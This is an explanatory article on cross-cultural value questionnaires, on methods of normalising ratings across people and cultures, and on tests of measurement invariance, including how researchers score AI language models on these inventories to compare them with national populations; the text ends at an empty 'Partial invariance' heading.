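# Cross-Cultural Value Inventories, Normalisation and the Fairness of AI Values Across Populations

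## Value inventories and how AI models came to be scored on them

A value inventory is a questionnaire that scores how important a set of broad goals, such as security or independence, is to the person answering it. Psychologists and sociologists have long used such questionnaires to compare individuals and, since the 1980s, nations. In the 2020s, researchers began giving the same questionnaires to AI models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots. They use the answers to work out which country's people a model most resembles, and many then judge whether the model is fair to different populations.

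The usual definition of a value comes from the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. A value is therefore broader than an attitude, which concerns a particular object or policy. It matters mainly for its rank among a person's other values, since most people want both safety and adventure, for example, but differ in which they would give up first.

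A goal of this kind is a construct, a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and try to measure with a set of questions. Each question or statement in the set is an item, and the graded answers form a rating scale. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests on AI, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers using this method assume the construct causes the answers. On this assumption, someone rates the security items high because security matters to them, not because of the wording or a habit of choosing high numbers.

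### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three needs that every society has to meet: the needs of people as biological organisms, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, follows from the fact that groups fall apart unless members restrain impulses that hurt others. The ten are:

- self-direction (independent thought and action)
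- stimulation (novelty and excitement)
- hedonism (pleasure)
- achievement (success by social standards)
- power (status and control over people and resources)
- security (safety and stability)
- conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms)
- tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion)
- benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself)
- universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature)

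The theory's more distinctive claim is that the ten values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Achievement sits next to power because a person seeking success can pursue power through the same actions, and opposite benevolence because seeking success tends to get in the way of helping others. Two broad oppositions summarise the circle. Power and achievement (self-enhancement) oppose universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence), while self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) oppose security, conformity and tradition (conservation). Hedonism shares something with both openness and self-enhancement.

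In this circular arrangement, if voting for the left correlates most strongly with universalism and least with security, its correlations with the other values should fall steadily as one moves round the circle from universalism to security. Schwartz reports evidence from 67 nations for the circular structure, which describes which values are compatible and which conflict. Two populations can have exactly the same structure and still disagree about how much tradition matters, and further evidence is needed to show that their average scores for tradition are comparable.

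The number ten was somewhat arbitrary, since Schwartz thought of the circle of values as a continuum, like the colour wheel. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into nineteen narrower values. For example, they split security into personal and societal security, citing a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, while concern for personal security did not predict it. They also added two values that lie between the old ones, humility and face (keeping one's public image and avoiding humiliation).

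### The questionnaires

Schwartz and colleagues have written several inventories for these values, first the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) and later the Portrait Values Questionnaires (PVQ).

| Questionnaire | Items | Values scored | Form of an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 56 or 57 | 10 | A named value with a short gloss |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | 10 | A two-sentence portrait of a person |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | 10 | A two-sentence portrait of a person |
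| PVQ-57 (PVQ-5X, later PVQ-RR) | 57 | 19 | A one-sentence portrait of a person |
| New Human Values Scale | 20 | 10 or 19 | A one-sentence, gender-neutral portrait |

A portrait item describes a person, and respondents say how similar that person is to them. "Obeying all the laws is important to her" is a conformity item in the 57-item version. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) explain in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* that this version uses single sentences because respondents could agree with one half of an older two-sentence portrait and not the other. It also has three items for every value, while the PVQ-21 has three for universalism and two for each of the others.

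Much of the human data comes from the PVQ-21, which the European Social Survey gave to random samples across Europe every two years from 2002. According to scoring documentation from GESIS, the German social-science archive, answers run from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"), and analysts usually reverse them so that a high number means an important value. For example, a respondent might answer "not like me" about a person who wants to be rich and "a little like me" about one who wants respect and obedience. Reversed, these ratings are 2 and 3, and their mean, 2.5, is the respondent's score for power. GESIS recommends subtracting each respondent's average over all 21 items, a step called centring, which is meant to offset differences in how people use the scale. If this respondent's average is 4.3, the centred score for power is −1.8, which means that power matters much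 less to this person than values in general do.

*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the 20-item replacement for the earlier scale that the European Social Survey adopted for its 2025–26 round. The new version measures eighteen of its nineteen values with one item each. Its scores are not directly comparable with those from the old version, so a model's answers to the new items need to be compared with human data collected using the same items.

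### The ten questions behind the cultural map

The other inventory that AI researchers use most began as a by-product of the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, work and family in representative national samples. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use ten of the survey's questions to plot each country as a point on a chart called the cultural map.

Five of the questions bear mainly on the vertical axis, from traditional to secular-rational values: how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, and an index of whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination. The other five bear on the horizontal axis, from survival to self-expression values: happiness, trust in other people, whether homosexuality is justifiable,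 whether the respondent has signed or might sign a petition, and an index of "post-materialism", for which respondents choose two of four national goals, some about order and prices and others about having a say. Several of these are not values in Schwartz's sense, such as happiness, which is a state, and signing a petition, which is an act. They are included because, across countries, answers to them vary together with answers about values.

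Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map in order to put AI models on it, and they describe the arithmetic. They started from 393,536 sets of answers, collected between 2005 and 2022 in 112 countries and territories. The questions have different scales (four steps for happiness, ten for the justifiability of abortion), so they standardised each answer by subtracting the question's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then ran a principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most from person to person, then for a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A further step, varimax rotation, turns the two axes so that each question counts heavily toward one and little toward the other. Finally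 they rescaled the two component scores, PC1 and PC2, with constants that the World Values Survey Association prescribes:

self-expression = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

secular-rational = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores, taken first within each survey year and then across years. The multipliers slightly affect distances measured on the map, because a one-unit gap in the component scores becomes 1.81 units horizontally but only 1.61 units vertically. The two axes together account for 39 per cent of the variation in individuals' answers, so the map leaves out most of the differences between respondents.

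It does better with nations. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) reports that two such dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries in a wider set of questions, and that countries' relative positions barely change from one survey wave to the next (the correlations are 0.95 and 0.92). The share of people who say God is very important to them ranges from 3 per cent in the most secular country to 98 per cent in the most religious. Schwartz's inventories show smaller differences between societies. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that most societies rank the ten values in a similar order.

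Some studies of AI also use the dimensions that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede built from surveys of IBM employees. His questionnaire now gives six scores: power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence.

### What "Western-derived" means

People often describe these inventories as Western-derived. The term could refer to the authors, the language of the source text, the theories behind the questions or the people who first answered them, and Schwartz's inventories are Western in some of these respects but not in others.

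Schwartz developed the theory at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) acknowledges Israeli and joint US–Israeli grants and the many researchers who gathered the data. The theory draws largely on American work, and Schwartz cites Milton Rokeach, Clyde Kluckhohn and Gordon Allport among his predecessors. The PVQ-21 is more plainly Western. National teams translated it from a source text in American English, and all 444 participants in the pilot study were in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

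The theory was tested internationally from early on. Schwartz's founding article of 1992 reported results from 20 countries. Local researchers in 18 countries also added items for values that they thought the survey had missed, and the analyses found no eleventh basic value. This is some evidence that the list is complete, but it is limited because the researchers assigned each new item to one of the existing ten values in advance and then checked whether it correlated as expected. For the nineteen values, the first trial of the new questionnaire covered 6,059 people in 10 countries, and its authors worked at institutions from Ankara and Moscow to Lisbon and Wellington. The label "Western-derived" fits the conceptual ancestry and English wording of these inventories but is mostly wrong as a description of the people who have answered them.

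The label is a better fit for the questions behind the map. They go back to a 1981 European survey set up by Jan Kerkhofs, a Catholic priest and theologian at Leuven, and Ruud de Moor, a sociologist at Tilburg. The European Values Study's *History* lists what the founders wanted to know, including whether Europeans share common values and whether Christian values still permeate European life. According to the study's *Survey 1981*, the technical group that wrote the questionnaire came largely from polling firms in London, Allensbach and Paris. The master questionnaire was in English, and the combined data cover 16 countries, all in Western Europe or North America. *The Cases of the European Values Study and the European Social Survey* (Kropp, 2017) counts 90 items on religion and morals among the survey's 355, and finds that the team took many items ready-made from earlier surveys, including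 Inglehart's post-materialism scale.

The World Values Survey grew out of this project when researchers repeated it in 14 more countries, by the Finnish Social Science Data Archive's count. The two axes came later, from an analysis of 43 societies surveyed around 1990, and reappeared when 23 more countries joined. The map therefore drew on a wider range of societies than the questions did. Inglehart and Welzel (2005) acknowledge in *Exploring the Unknown* that the early waves still over-represented rich countries, where money and colleagues were easier to find. Up to the mid-1990s, the only predominantly Islamic societies in the data were Turkey, Albania, Azerbaijan, Bangladesh and Pakistan, and the first three had lived under governments that worked hard to reduce the influence of Islam.

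The map is based on modernisation theory, which holds that economic development changes culture in predictable ways. The theory belongs to a tradition of European and American social thought that runs from Karl Marx to Daniel Bell. In Inglehart and Welzel's revised version, industrialisation pushes societies toward secular-rational values and the security of post-industrial life pushes them toward self-expression, while religious heritage has a lasting influence. They insist that modernisation is not Westernisation, and cite East Asia's growth. That is a fair reply to the charge that the theory makes the West every society's destination, but it does not change where the questions came from, or that a European debate about secularisation determined which topics got the most space.

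### Why researchers give these inventories to AI models

People in nearly every country use language models to help write emails, essays and advice, but the models' training text over-represents some parts of the world. Tao and colleagues worry that a culturally biased model could alter what its users say, for instance by making them sound more trusting or more liberal than they are, and that many small shifts could add up. They urge developers to monitor their models for this bias and test remedies. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024) focuses on chatbots in mental health care, where a therapist's values can clash with a client's.

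Existing inventories are also practical because large surveys have already collected human scores on them. A value question has no correct answer, so a model's score means little without human scores to compare it with. The 2024 mental health study gave the 57-item PVQ to four models and could immediately compare their scores with published results for 53,472 people in 49 nations. *Implicit bias in digital health* (2025) makes a similar case for the World Values Survey, citing its careful sampling, its standard questions, and its focus on values, which change slowly, unlike opinion on social media. Ye and colleagues find that Schwartz's theory is the most widely used framework for values in this research. They also define "construct" more modestly for models, as a systematic pattern in responses, and make no claim about an inner state.

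The procedure copies the human survey closely. Tao and colleagues told each model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey question, gave it the question and the scale, and allowed only a number or an option in reply. They standardised the replies with the human means and standard deviations, applied the weights from the human analysis, and so obtained a point on the map. Between an item and a judgement about fairness there are then six steps:

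1. An item describes a goal, such as being rich and owning expensive things.
2. A person picks a rating.
3. Analysts normalise the ratings, that is, transform them to make people or groups comparable. Centring is one way.
4. They average the scores within each country to get its population profile, and compare the profiles.
5. A model answers the same items and gets a score by the same rules. The score describes its stated values, which may differ from what shows in its ordinary output.
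6. Someone measures how far the model is from each population and concludes that it favours those it is near and is unfair to those it is far from.

An error at an early step carries through to the final result. In the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, before any centring, Germans averaged 2.70 on the wealth item and respondents across all 29 countries averaged 3.10. The notes for translators explain that "expensive" in this item means costing a lot, not luxurious. If a translation missed that distinction, or if Germans use the scale a little differently, part of the 0.40 gap does not reflect how much Germans care about money. Every model's measured distance from Germany would then also be wrong, however carefully the researchers had questioned the model.

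## How ratings are normalised across people and cultures

Suppose Ana and Ben rate four values on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 means "very much like me". Ana gives self-direction a 6, benevolence and security a 5 each, and power a 4. Ben gives the same values 4, 3, 3 and 2. They have the same priorities, but Ben rates every value two points lower. Ana may care more about all four values, or she may just tend to choose higher numbers. The ratings would be the same either way, so anyone who corrects them has to assume something about the cause.

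### Response styles

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever the item says. *Standardization in psychological research* (Fischer and Milfont, 2010) describes two main ones. In acquiescent responding, a person tends to agree with everything, and may give 4 out of 5 both to being outgoing and to being shy, which raises their average. In extreme responding, a person favours the ends of the scale. A fairly outgoing person gives 5 to being outgoing and 1 to being shy when 4 and 2 would be more accurate, which widens the spread of their ratings. Other people keep to the middle. Fischer and Milfont cite Japanese participants, who typically choose the midpoint whatever the item. A survey may therefore find Japanese and American workers equally committed to their jobs even when their behaviour suggests that the Japanese workers are much more committed.

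Response styles can also distort correlations. Suppose that in each of two groups, people who report laughing more also report crying less. If one group gives higher answers to both questions, pooling the groups can shrink this negative correlation to zero or make it positive.

Mayer and Siegenthaler's *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Styles in the Value of Children Study* (2017) reports that acquiescence is stronger in collectivist societies and in those that accept steep hierarchies, where agreeing may be part of staying in harmony with one's group. Studies of the link between extreme responding and culture have had mixed results. Mayer and Siegenthaler also describe socially desirable responding, in which people give the answers that others would approve of. It depends on what the item says, so a correction that treats all items alike will not remove it. Socially desirable responding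 may matter less for values than expected. Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, which recommended the questionnaire that became the PVQ-21, cites evidence from Finland and Israel that people who present themselves favourably are no more likely than others to call values important.

Researchers usually detect acquiescence by including reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the construct. Someone who agrees with both the regular and the reverse-keyed items is probably acquiescing. The PVQ-21 has no reverse-keyed items, because every portrait describes a person who holds the value being measured. A high average on it could therefore come from acquiescence, from strong values or from both.

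### Centring on the person's mean

Centring is the commonest correction. If x is a rating and m is the mean of all that person's ratings:

centred score = x − m

Ana's mean rating is 5 and Ben's is 3, so subtracting each person's mean turns both sets of ratings into +1, 0, 0, −1. This is correct if Ana just gives higher ratings than Ben to goals they care about equally. But if she cares more than he does about all four goals, centring has erased a real difference that can't be recovered from the centred scores.

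Fischer and Milfont compare centring to dividing a pie of fixed size, since a centred score can rise only if another falls. In their other example, a mouse's tail may be longer than an elephant's relative to the rest of the animal's body, even though it is much shorter in actual length.

Countries' scores can be centred in the same way. A country's average centred score for an item is its raw average for that item minus its average over all items. On the wealth item, the raw averages for Germans and the full European sample differ by 0.40 points. The item means published by GESIS average 4.30 for Germans and 4.33 for the full sample across all 21 items, so centring narrows the gap only to 0.37. A general German habit of ticking lower numbers therefore explains almost none of it. A misleading translation of "expensive" could still explain a good deal, because centring subtracts the same amount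 from every item and so cannot correct an error in just one. A separate test of measurement invariance is needed to establish whether centred scores are comparable across countries.

Researchers can centre scores without deciding to. RDocumentation's *svs* describes a function in the statistical language R that scores the Schwartz Value Survey and centres the results unless the user turns this off.

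### Correcting for spread as well

Centring does nothing about extreme responding. If Carla rates four values 6, 4, 4 and 2 and Dan rates them 5, 4, 4 and 3, their centred scores are +2, 0, 0, −2 and +1, 0, 0, −1. Dividing by the standard deviation of each person's ratings, s, removes this difference too:

standardised score = (x − m) / s

Carla's standard deviation is 1.41 and Dan's is 0.71, so both end up with +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41.

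Schwartz advises against dividing by each person's standard deviation for two reasons. He considers differences in spread real, since some people distinguish more sharply among their values than others do. Division also magnifies random error. Someone who answers 4 to twenty items and 5 to one, perhaps by mistake, has a standard deviation of only 0.21, which puts the 5 about 4.5 standard deviations above that person's mean.

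### Standardising within a culture

Other methods use a group's average instead of a person's. Researchers can standardise each item as for the cultural map, but with each country's own mean and standard deviation. A Pole's standardised score for tradition, called a z-score, then shows how traditional that person is by Polish standards. Every country's average becomes zero, so these scores cannot show which country values tradition more. But when researchers pool several countries to study how items correlate, they can use z-scores to keep differences between the countries' averages from distorting the result, as in the example of laughing and crying.

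Within-culture standardisation subtracts a country's mean rating, taken over all respondents and items, from every rating in that country. This preserves differences between items and between individuals in the same country. If everyone answers every item, the country's average profile is the same as it would be after centring each person's ratings on their own mean, because the mean of the personal means is the country's overall mean.

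Double standardisation corrects first within the person and then within the culture. Using means only, the result is:

x − person's mean − culture's mean for that item + culture's overall mean

Each person's scores now average zero, and so do the scores for each item within each culture. Some cross-cultural psychologists have recommended this method for finding "culture-free" dimensions, but it removes every difference between countries' average profiles, which a comparison of populations needs.

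### Using the mean as a covariate

Researchers can also leave the ratings as they are and add the person's mean to the statistical analysis as a covariate, a variable whose influence the analysis holds constant:

outcome = a + b × (rating of the value) + c × m + error

Here b measures how the outcome differs between people who have the same mean rating, m, but rate this value differently. To compare groups, researchers estimate a multiple of m from the data and subtract it from the ratings. Centring fixes this multiple at 1 for every item. Ratings of some items may rise more slowly than m, in which case centring subtracts too much from them.

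Schwartz lists this as the most frequent correction in value research, with centring as the alternative. He argues that centring has an advantage over full standardisation because it leaves the spread of each person's answers unchanged and does not multiply errors. But centring still removes each person's mean, so researchers cannot tell whether someone with a higher mean cares more about the values or just tends to choose higher ratings.

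### Measuring the habit with other questions

One way round this problem is to estimate a person's response style from questions that have nothing to do with the values under study. Mayer and Siegenthaler tried this on mothers from 16 cultural groups who had rated ten statements about family values, such as that children should obey their parents. From the rest of the survey they picked 12 items on different topics that hardly correlated with one another. A group that scores high on such a mixed set probably does so out of habit. They then subtracted the mean of these 12 items from the family-values score and, in another version, also divided by their spread. These are the results for five of the groups, with each group's rank among the 16:

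| Mothers in | Raw score (rank) | Mean subtracted (rank) | Also divided by spread (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South India | 4.70 (joint 1st) | 1.30 (2nd) | 0.80 (joint 7th) |
| South Africa | 4.68 (3rd) | 1.15 (joint 5th) | 0.75 (joint 10th) |
| China | 4.25 (joint 11th) | 1.07 (joint 8th) | 0.91 (4th) |
| Russia | 4.25 (joint 11th) | 1.14 (7th) | 1.05 (1st) |
| Germany | 3.90 (16th) | 0.73 (16th) | 0.56 (16th) |

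German mothers come last under every method, but Russian mothers move from joint eleventh to first. Most of that rise comes from dividing by the spread. The figures imply a spread of about 1.1 points on the 12 items in Russia and 1.6 in South India, so the same lead over the average produces a much higher score in Russia. Culture accounted for 23 per cent of the variation among mothers in the raw scores and 8 to 15 per cent after the corrections.

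The corrections changed which axis of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map the family values seemed to follow more closely. The groups' raw scores correlated at −0.79 with the traditional to secular-rational axis and at −0.50 with the survival to self-expression axis. After subtraction and division, the correlations were −0.33 and −0.79. These figures are imprecise because there were only 15 or 16 groups, but a researcher could draw opposite conclusions from the same answers depending on whether the scores were corrected.

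Mayer and Siegenthaler also tested the calibrated sigma method, which gives each point on the scale a new value according to how often a group uses it. For a 5, the method adds the share of answers below 5 to half the share at 5, then finds the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion below it. If a group chooses 5 for 35 per cent of the unrelated items, the proportion is 0.825 and a 5 becomes 0.94. If it chooses 5 for 20 per cent, the proportion is 0.90 and a 5 becomes 1.28. A 5 therefore counts for more in groups that use it less often. The results closely resembled those from subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread.

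Anchoring vignettes measure scale use more directly. Respondents rate themselves and also one or more fictional people, whose descriptions are the same for everyone. Researchers then record where the self-rating falls relative to the fictional person. With one vignette, the corrected score is:

- 1 if the self-rating is below the rating of the vignette
- 2 if the two are equal
- 3 if the self-rating is above it

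Suppose Ana and Ben both read about a man who locks his doors at night but takes no other precautions, and rate how much he cares about security. If Ana gives both him and herself a 5, her corrected score is 2, because she rates herself level with him. If Ben gives him a 2 and himself a 3, his corrected score is 3, because he rates himself above the man. Ben therefore cares more about security than Ana, despite his lower self-rating. Had Ana also given the man a 2, her higher self-rating would have looked genuine. In principle, researchers can use vignettes to distinguish strong values from a habit of giving high ratings, which they cannot do with centring. This works only if people judge themselves and the fictional person by the same standard, and if everyone understands the description in the same way, which is hard to ensure across languages. Schwartz's portraits also describe fictional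 people, but they do not serve this purpose because respondents say only how similar each person is to themselves.

### Ranking and forced choice

Some questionnaires avoid the problem by asking for rankings instead of ratings. Milton Rokeach's earlier value survey had respondents rank two separate lists of 18 values by importance. Nobody can rank everything high, since the ranks of k values always add up to k(k + 1)/2, which is 10 for four values. Ana and Ben would both put self-direction first and power last. Ranking therefore normalises by design, and has the same drawback as centring. It also doesn't record how far apart the values are, and it forces respondents to break ties.

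In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) distinguishes ranking, which gives the relative importance of each value, from rating, which gives its absolute importance. The Schwartz Value Survey combines the two. Respondents first pick their most and least important values from a list, then use those as anchors for rating the rest. The portrait questionnaires use ratings only.

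In forced-choice questionnaires, respondents rank small sets of statements by how well each describes them. Simple scoring awards points by position, so everyone gets the same total. *Thurstonian* models instead assume that each statement has some unobserved appeal to the respondent, which depends on the traits it measures plus chance, and that the respondent ranks the more appealing statement higher. Researchers can then estimate the traits from many such comparisons. *Investigating the Normativity of Trait Estimates From Multidimensional Forced-Choice Data* explains that these estimates are meant to be normative, that is, comparable from one person to another. The comparison between people depends on whether the model describes the choices correctly.

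### The negative correlations that centring creates

Centred scores always add up to zero, so if one is high, others must be low. This creates negative correlations among them even if the underlying values are unrelated. Suppose there are k centred scores with the same variance, v, and an average correlation of r. Their sum never varies, so its variance is zero. The variance of a sum is the sum of the k variances plus the k(k − 1) covariances, each of which averages rv:

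kv + k(k − 1)rv = 0, and therefore r = −1/(k − 1)

With ten scores the average correlation is −0.11, with four it is −0.33, and with two it has to be −1.

This is a problem for factor analysis, the standard method for finding out which items measure the same construct, because it works from correlations. Fischer and Milfont tested the effect using 150 students' answers to a 50-item questionnaire on five personality traits. They extracted five factors before and after standardising the answers within each person, then measured the agreement between the two sets. Two factors had agreement scores of 0.97 and 0.98, above the 0.95 threshold for good agreement, but the others scored 0.92, 0.86 and 0.77. This questionnaire was a favourable case, because half its items were negatively phrased and the average correlation between items was close to zero.

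The effect matters for Schwartz's theory, which holds that opposite values conflict. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined the raw answers of 54,673 people in the 2012 European Social Survey. They found that 98 per cent of the correlations between the ten values were positive, with an average of 0.27 and a minimum of −0.04. Europeans who rate power high do not, on the whole, rate universalism low. Centring forces many correlations to become negative, so a negative correlation between centred scores is weak evidence that two values conflict. Borg and Bardi still found Schwartz's circle of values in the raw data, because opposite values correlate less strongly than neighbouring ones, though centring made the circle rounder.

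GESIS recommends raw scores for studying how values relate to one another and for regressions that use several values as predictors. It recommends centred scores for comparing the priorities of individuals or groups and for correlating single values with other variables.

### Whether to centre

Schwartz argues for centring on the grounds that almost any action serves some values and works against others. Going to church, for instance, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while conflicting with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. In his view, whether a person goes depends on the relative importance of these values, so researchers should measure that. Centring subtracts the same mean from all of a person's ratings, so the differences between them stay the same. If behaviour depends only on those differences, centring loses no relevant information.

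Borg and Bardi doubt that this is all that matters. A person's mean rating may reflect how "value-guided" they are in general, so someone who rates every value low may care little about guiding principles of any kind. In their six samples, the mean correlated at 0.978 or more with the first principal component of the ten value scores. Centring removes nearly all of this component, which accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in the European sample.

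They tested whether the mean has a meaning of its own by correlating it with other answers in the same survey. It correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life, 0.21 with optimism, 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself and 0.17 with having had a lot of energy in the past week. Its correlations with religiosity (0.11) and attending services (0.07) were weaker, as one would expect if being guided by values in general matters less for specific behaviour. Centring reduced the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11, and using the mean as a covariate reduced it to 0.12. The correlation between tradition and religiosity fell only from 0.33 to 0.30.

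These correlations are modest, and response style could produce some of them. The questions about optimism and feeling positive about oneself asked respondents to agree or disagree, so people who agree with everything would score high on both the values and well-being. That explanation works less well for the question about energy, which asked how much of the time respondents had it, and the one about direction, which used a scale from "not at all" to "completely". A general habit of giving rosy answers could still affect all four. Borg and Bardi conclude that it is premature to discard the mean routinely, but leave open whether to centre.

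Centring can also make results harder to interpret. In the same European data, people who rated tradition higher reported slightly worse health (a correlation of −0.10), and centring strengthened the correlation to −0.22. This is partly because a high centred score for tradition implies lower scores for other values, such as stimulation and hedonism. Those two values are associated with good health, perhaps because younger people rate them higher.

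Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, simulated ratings so that the true values behind them were known. When a common factor raised or lowered all of a person's ratings together, centred scores were generally closer to the true values than raw scores were. The exception was when the values were consistently and positively correlated. People who hold one value strongly then tend to hold the others strongly too, so centring removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. An earlier version of the paper, Rudnev (2020), also reports that centring increased bias when the values were correlated with the common factor. Raw scores did badly when the common factor varied a lot compared with the values, or when the values were negatively correlated.

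Rudnev concludes that no general advice is possible. The positive correlations that Borg and Bardi found among Europeans could arise because acquiescence raised all the ratings, in which case centring helps, or because some people care more about everything, in which case it does harm. Researchers cannot tell from the ratings which explanation is right. Rudnev therefore asks them for an explicit theory of what the common factor is in their setting, and that theory may differ between Europeans, Russian mothers and an AI model.

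## What measurement invariance requires and how it is tested

Centring and the other corrections work on ratings that people have already given. Whether ratings from two populations are comparable also depends on how each item relates to the construct behind it. Psychologists describe that relation with an equation:

rating = intercept + loading × construct + error

A construct has no natural unit, so researchers choose one, for example by setting the average level in a reference country to 0 and the standard deviation there to 1. The intercept is then the average rating that people at level 0 give the item. The loading is how many scale points the rating rises for each extra unit of the construct. The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as a misreading or a passing mood.

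The 57-item PVQ has three items for tradition. They describe someone who wants to maintain traditional values or beliefs, someone who wants to follow the customs of their family or a religion, and someone who strongly values their culture's traditional practices. Suppose the item about customs has an intercept of 4.0 and a loading of 0.8. A person one unit above the reference level then has an expected rating of 4.8. If this person ticks 5, the error is 0.2.

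Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of a construct answer its items alike, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the ratings, ξ for the construct, y for a particular level of it, g for a group, and F for the distribution of the ratings. Invariance requires that the ratings of Poles and Portuguese who value tradition to the same degree have the same average and the same spread. Once we know how much someone values tradition, learning their nationality should not improve our guess about their answers.

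The definition allows Poles and Portuguese to differ in how much they value tradition. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues explain in their methods review, *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (2023), that invariance makes scores comparable without requiring them to be equal. Without invariance, comparing two countries' scores doesn't reliably show whether their values differ.

Researchers cannot observe a person's true level of a construct, so they cannot check the definition directly by comparing people at the same level. Instead, they estimate the intercepts and loadings from each group's answers and test whether they are equal across groups.

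### Three levels of invariance

Invariance comes in three rising levels, each of which permits more comparisons.

| Level | What has to be the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which construct | No scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the construct relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the construct as well |

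Configural invariance would fail if, say, the item about customs grouped with the other tradition items in one country but with the conformity items in another. The two countries' "tradition" scores would then measure different things.

Comparing relationships across countries requires equal loadings. Suppose that older people value tradition more, to the same extent in countries A and B. The covariance between an item and age equals the item's loading times the covariance between tradition and age. If the loading is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, the item's covariance with age is twice as large in A, even though tradition is equally related to age in both countries. Unequal intercepts don't affect this comparison, because adding a constant to everyone's rating leaves a covariance unchanged.

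They matter as soon as researchers compare averages. If the loadings are equal, averaging the measurement equation over each country gives:

gap in average ratings = gap in intercepts + loading × gap in average levels of the construct

Suppose people in A and B value tradition equally, but people in B rate the item about customs 0.9 points lower, perhaps because it mentions religion and B is a secular country where family customs are strong. The item's intercept is then 4.0 in A and 3.1 in B, and the average ratings differ even though the average levels of tradition don't. A population profile consists of averages, so comparing profiles requires scalar invariance.

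*Bias and Equivalence*, an overview of cross-cultural testing, distinguishes metric from scalar invariance by units and zero points. Under metric invariance, scores have the same unit in every population but may have different zero points, like temperatures in degrees Celsius and kelvins. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both scales, so one can compare how much two cities warm up in summer. But one can't tell that a city at 290 kelvins is colder than a city at 20 degrees Celsius without knowing that the zero points are 273 degrees apart. Under scalar invariance, the scores also have the same zero point.

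A fourth level, strict invariance, requires the errors to have the same variance in every group. Most researchers skip it because comparisons of averages and relationships do not depend on it.

### Multigroup factor analysis

The standard test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers specify in advance which items measure which construct, and software estimates the loadings, intercepts and error variances that best reproduce the means, variances and covariances of the ratings in each country. For instance, the predicted covariance between two items that measure the same construct is the product of their loadings and the construct's variance, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 and a variance of 1 give 0.40. The closer the predicted means, variances and covariances are to the observed ones, the better the fit.

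The researchers fit three versions of the model in turn:

1. The configural version assigns the same items to each construct everywhere, but lets every country have its own loadings and intercepts.
2. The metric version forces the loadings to be equal across countries.
3. The scalar version forces the intercepts to be equal as well.

Each version of the model has fewer free parameters than the one before, so its fit can only stay the same or get worse. If the fit gets much worse, the countries probably differ in the parameters the researchers just set equal.

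With three tradition items and two countries, the data contain six average ratings. The scalar version has to reproduce them with only three intercepts and one gap in average tradition, since the loadings are estimated from the covariances. In the example, B's average is 0.9 lower than A's on the customs item and the same as A's on the other two. No single gap in tradition can produce that pattern, so the scalar version fits badly.

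Testing scalar invariance requires more than one item per construct. With one item and two groups, there are only two averages to reproduce, and one intercept and one difference between the groups on the construct will always reproduce them perfectly. Researchers therefore cannot test scalar invariance separately for the single-item values in the New Human Values Scale.

Researchers test each level of invariance by measuring how much worse the model fits than at the level below. They originally used a chi-square test, which checks whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would explain. In large samples, even trivial differences between countries can make a model fail this test, so most researchers now use the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than assuming that the items are unrelated. By convention, a level of invariance holds if the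 CFI falls by no more than about 0.01.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of support for military AI in nine countries, illustrates the rule. When the researchers treated support as a single attitude, the CFI fell by an acceptable 0.002 at the metric level, but by 0.015 at the scalar level, which is too much. When they separated support for lethal uses from support for non-lethal uses, the falls were 0.001 and 0.009, so scalar invariance just passed. Whether the same data passed therefore depended on how the researchers divided the construct. They treat their country averages as approximate, which seems right for a result so close to an arbitrary cutoff.

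Leitgöb and colleagues report that full invariance is rare in survey data. They cite a 2014 review in which only a very small share of comparative social science studies had tested for invariance before comparing groups. Testing has since become much more common. Researchers whose scale fails at the scalar level usually turn to one of three looser tests.

### Partial invariance

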